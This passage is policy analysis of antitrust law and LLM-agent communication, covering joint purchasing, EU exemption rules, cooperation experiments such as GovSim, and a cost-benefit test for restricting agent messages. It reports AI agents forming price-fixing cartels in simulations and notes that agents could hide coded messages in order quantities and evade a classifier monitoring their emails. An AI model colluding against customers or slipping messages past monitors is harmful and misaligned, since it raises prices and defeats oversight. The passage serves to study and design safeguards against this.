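Three vending sellers that pool an order have to agree on a product, a quantity and a delivery date, but not on what to charge customers. A $2.15 price floor in the email arranging the order would therefore be a naked restraint. Sometimes a venture requires a joint price. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat a single fee for a licence to thousands of composers' music as automatically illegal, because no composer could have offered such a licence alone.

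The Supreme Court has also allowed rivals to warn one another about fraud. In a 1925 case, some builders had ordered more cement at an old fixed price than their jobs required, and the Court let cement makers share details of these contracts to stop the practice. Competitors get less protection when they abuse the process of setting standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

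In the EU, Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It leaves the firms facing competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

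The firms have to prove all four. The vending sellers could probably show that pooling orders lowers their costs, but they would also have to show that customers benefit, which is hard if the sellers keep the whole saving. They may not need the exemption, because the European Commission says in its guidelines that joint purchasing is unlikely to cause problems if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The vending agents bought very little from their suppliers, but they shared the customers on one street, so they might well exceed 15% of the market where they sell. The Commission would then look at the arrangement more closely.

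EU law also offers a model for sharing warnings. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish register through which lenders shared borrowers' payment records. It held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify one another through the register, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. A register of faulty or compromised agents could follow the same rules.

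American firms have less official guidance, because the antitrust agencies have not yet replaced the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in 2024. The Justice Department acknowledges that many collaborations between competitors lower costs and help pay for innovation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers a harder case, in which competing AI firms agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Unlike a warning about a security flaw, such an agreement restricts what each firm can decide to sell, so the firms would need a much better explanation of why safety requires it.

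### Sharing a lake

Experiments with LLM agents suggest that the benefits of communication can be large. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource they can exhaust. In one version, the agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, find out what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the lake collapses.

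In a 12-month fishing game, agents sharing a lake can together catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 600 tons over the game. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get only 100 tons. Most of the 15 models did badly even when the agents could talk to each other. The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last all 12 months in 53% of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios.

Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussion for the four models that had survived most often. Agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22% compared with those that could. In most of the conversations, agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

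Agents may be able to get some of this benefit without communicating. In another test, each agent's memory included an added sentence stating how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink, and groups survived about four months longer on average. A principal that gives its agent this information, or a service that sets a quota for each agent, could make some of the discussion unnecessary.

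### Newer cooperation experiments

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a public goods game. Each of five agents received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. If everyone contributed everything, each agent ended up with 32 tokens. An agent that kept all its tokens while the other four contributed all of theirs ended up with 45.6.

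Agents contributed at least something 59% of the time without communication, 70% when they could send only private messages to one another, and 92% when they could message the whole group. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). Seyedin and colleagues explain that private messages allowed side deals and unenforceable promises, while public messages created norms that agents then followed. "Public" here means visible to all five players. An email to every member of a cartel would be public in the same sense, so the result doesn't show that openness within a group protects anyone outside it.

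Even very short messages can help when the players' interests are aligned. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player that cooperates alone loses out. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study in which letting four different models exchange one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Groups of two pairs from the same model families already cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages, and always did with them. A cartel is harder to sustain than cooperation in a stag hunt, because its members gain by cheating even if everyone else cooperates.

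Talking is often not enough to keep a group alive when resources are scarce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on the GovSim lake. All the agents could talk, but some groups could also write and vote on binding rules, such as fines for large catches. When fish were plentiful, 75% of the groups that could write rules survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of the groups that could only talk, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, nearly all groups failed, whether or not they could write rules.

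### Who bears the cost of cooperation

The agents in GovSim succeed by agreeing to catch less, much as a cartel succeeds by agreeing to sell less, but the cartel gains at its customers' expense. Overfishing destroys future catches, so restraint gives both the fishers and their customers more fish over time. When three vending machines raise the price of a bottle from $1.51 to $2.15 and still sell 90 a day, the sellers gain $57.60 a day and their customers lose the same amount. If some customers stop buying, customers lose more than the sellers gain. Reid and colleagues point out that firms usually benefit when their agents collude, while consumers bear the cost.

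One agreement can contain both kinds of restraint. If the fishers catch 50 of the lake's 100 tons of fish, the remaining 50 double and refill the lake. If they catch only 30, the lake also returns to 100 tons, because it can't hold more. An agreement to catch 30 tons therefore leaves no more fish for the next month than an agreement to catch 50, but it leaves less for customers.

In GovSim's fishing simulation, GPT-4-turbo tended to propose catches below the sustainable level. The simulation has no customers, so this caution harmed only the agents. In a real market, smaller catches could raise prices. An authority reading the agents' messages would see the same concern for the lake whether they agreed to fish at the sustainable level or below it. It would need to know how fast the fish reproduce to tell how much restraint was necessary.

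Agents use the same skills to manage a shared lake as to run a cartel. They propose a limit, promise to respect it and watch for cheats. A developer who trained agents never to do these things would make them worse at both.

### When is a restriction worth it?

A restriction is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

**p × H × r > B + E**

Here p is the chance that agents use the channel to collude, H is the harm if they do, and r is the share of that harm the restriction removes. B is the benefit lost, counting only what agents can't achieve another way, and E is the cost of enforcement. All amounts must cover the same period.

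The table applies the rule to the three vending machines over one year. A cartel that sells 90 bottles a day at $2.15 each instead of $1.51 costs customers about $21,000. The bargaining case uses the office that wants 500 bottles a month. All other figures are invented for illustration.

| | Rivals' private messages | Buyer–seller bargaining | Rivals' messages, if prices are enough to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
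| Chance of collusion (p) | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Harm (H) | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Share removed (r) | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Expected harm prevented | $5,250 | $210 | $210 |
| Benefit lost (B) | $1,000 | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| Enforcement (E) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Restrict? | Yes | No | No |

In this example, agents may still bargain because, to collude, a seller would have to pass its plans to rivals through a customer's agent, which is unlikely. A ban would make sense only if the chance of collusion exceeded about 32%.

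The other two cases differ only in r. If the agents can keep prices high by watching one another, a ban on messages blocks the useful ones and leaves customers paying almost as much as before. With these figures, the ban is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 19% of the harm.

An experiment could estimate r by dividing the fall in price after a ban by the original excess over the competitive price. If a ban lowers the price from 20 to 11 and the competitive price is 10, r is 0.9. Anthropic's pricing test can't be used to estimate r because it leaves out the prices.

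Andon Labs' simulations provide a little more evidence on p. One Claude model formed cartels in a third of its runs and another in three-quarters. Real firms risk fines and would probably restrain their agents more, so p may be lower outside a simulation.

The size of the lost benefit can also change whether a ban is worthwhile. In the first column, sellers can pool their orders through a supplier's website. If they can pool them only by email, and each bottle costs 35 cents more when they buy separately, a complete ban costs them about $11,500 a year in lost discounts alone, more than twice the harm it prevents. A ban on discussing retail prices would let them keep the discounts. Even if it removed only 40% of the harm and cost $2,000 to enforce, it would prevent $4,200 of expected harm and be worthwhile.

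### Narrower limits

A limit that applied only to communication between competing sellers would leave buyers and sellers free to bargain. It would be harder to apply when rivals are also one another's customers, as the vending agents sometimes were when they traded stock. A seller's agent could also pose as a shopper to learn a rival's discount. To enforce the limit, a marketplace would need to know which firm each agent represents, and Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system that lets any agent check this. A strict limit would also prevent rivals from warning one another or pooling orders.

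Limiting which subjects agents may discuss can still let useful messages through. Li and colleagues' codebook counts coordination on sales to customers as collusion, but not coordination on purchases from suppliers, and an email that does both counts as collusion. This rule is clear enough to put in an agent's instructions, but it needs an exception for large buyers, which can harm suppliers by agreeing on what to pay them. It is also hard to enforce when agents write free text, since the classifier that applied the codebook missed many misaligned emails. Reid and colleagues suggest structured messages instead, such as a fixed order form, though agents could still send coded messages through the quantities they enter.

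Limits on the age and detail of data suit market statistics, which the earlier tests of sensitivity were designed for, but they work badly for warnings. A report that a payment system is under attack is of little use 45 days later, and an average across five firms would hide which system is affected. A better rule for warnings would let agents report the fault immediately and in full, but not let them share prices, sales or production plans.

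Logging restricts useful communication the least, because agents can still discuss anything. How much harm it prevents depends on whether somebody outside the group reads the logs and can punish collusion. Holding each message until someone approves it would stop more proposals to collude, but the delays can also reduce cooperation. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, found that as delays grew, agents began to exploit partners slow to respond, although cooperation recovered when delays became very long. A marketplace could avoid these delays by delivering messages immediately and keeping copies to check later, but it would then discover some cartels only after they had raised prices.
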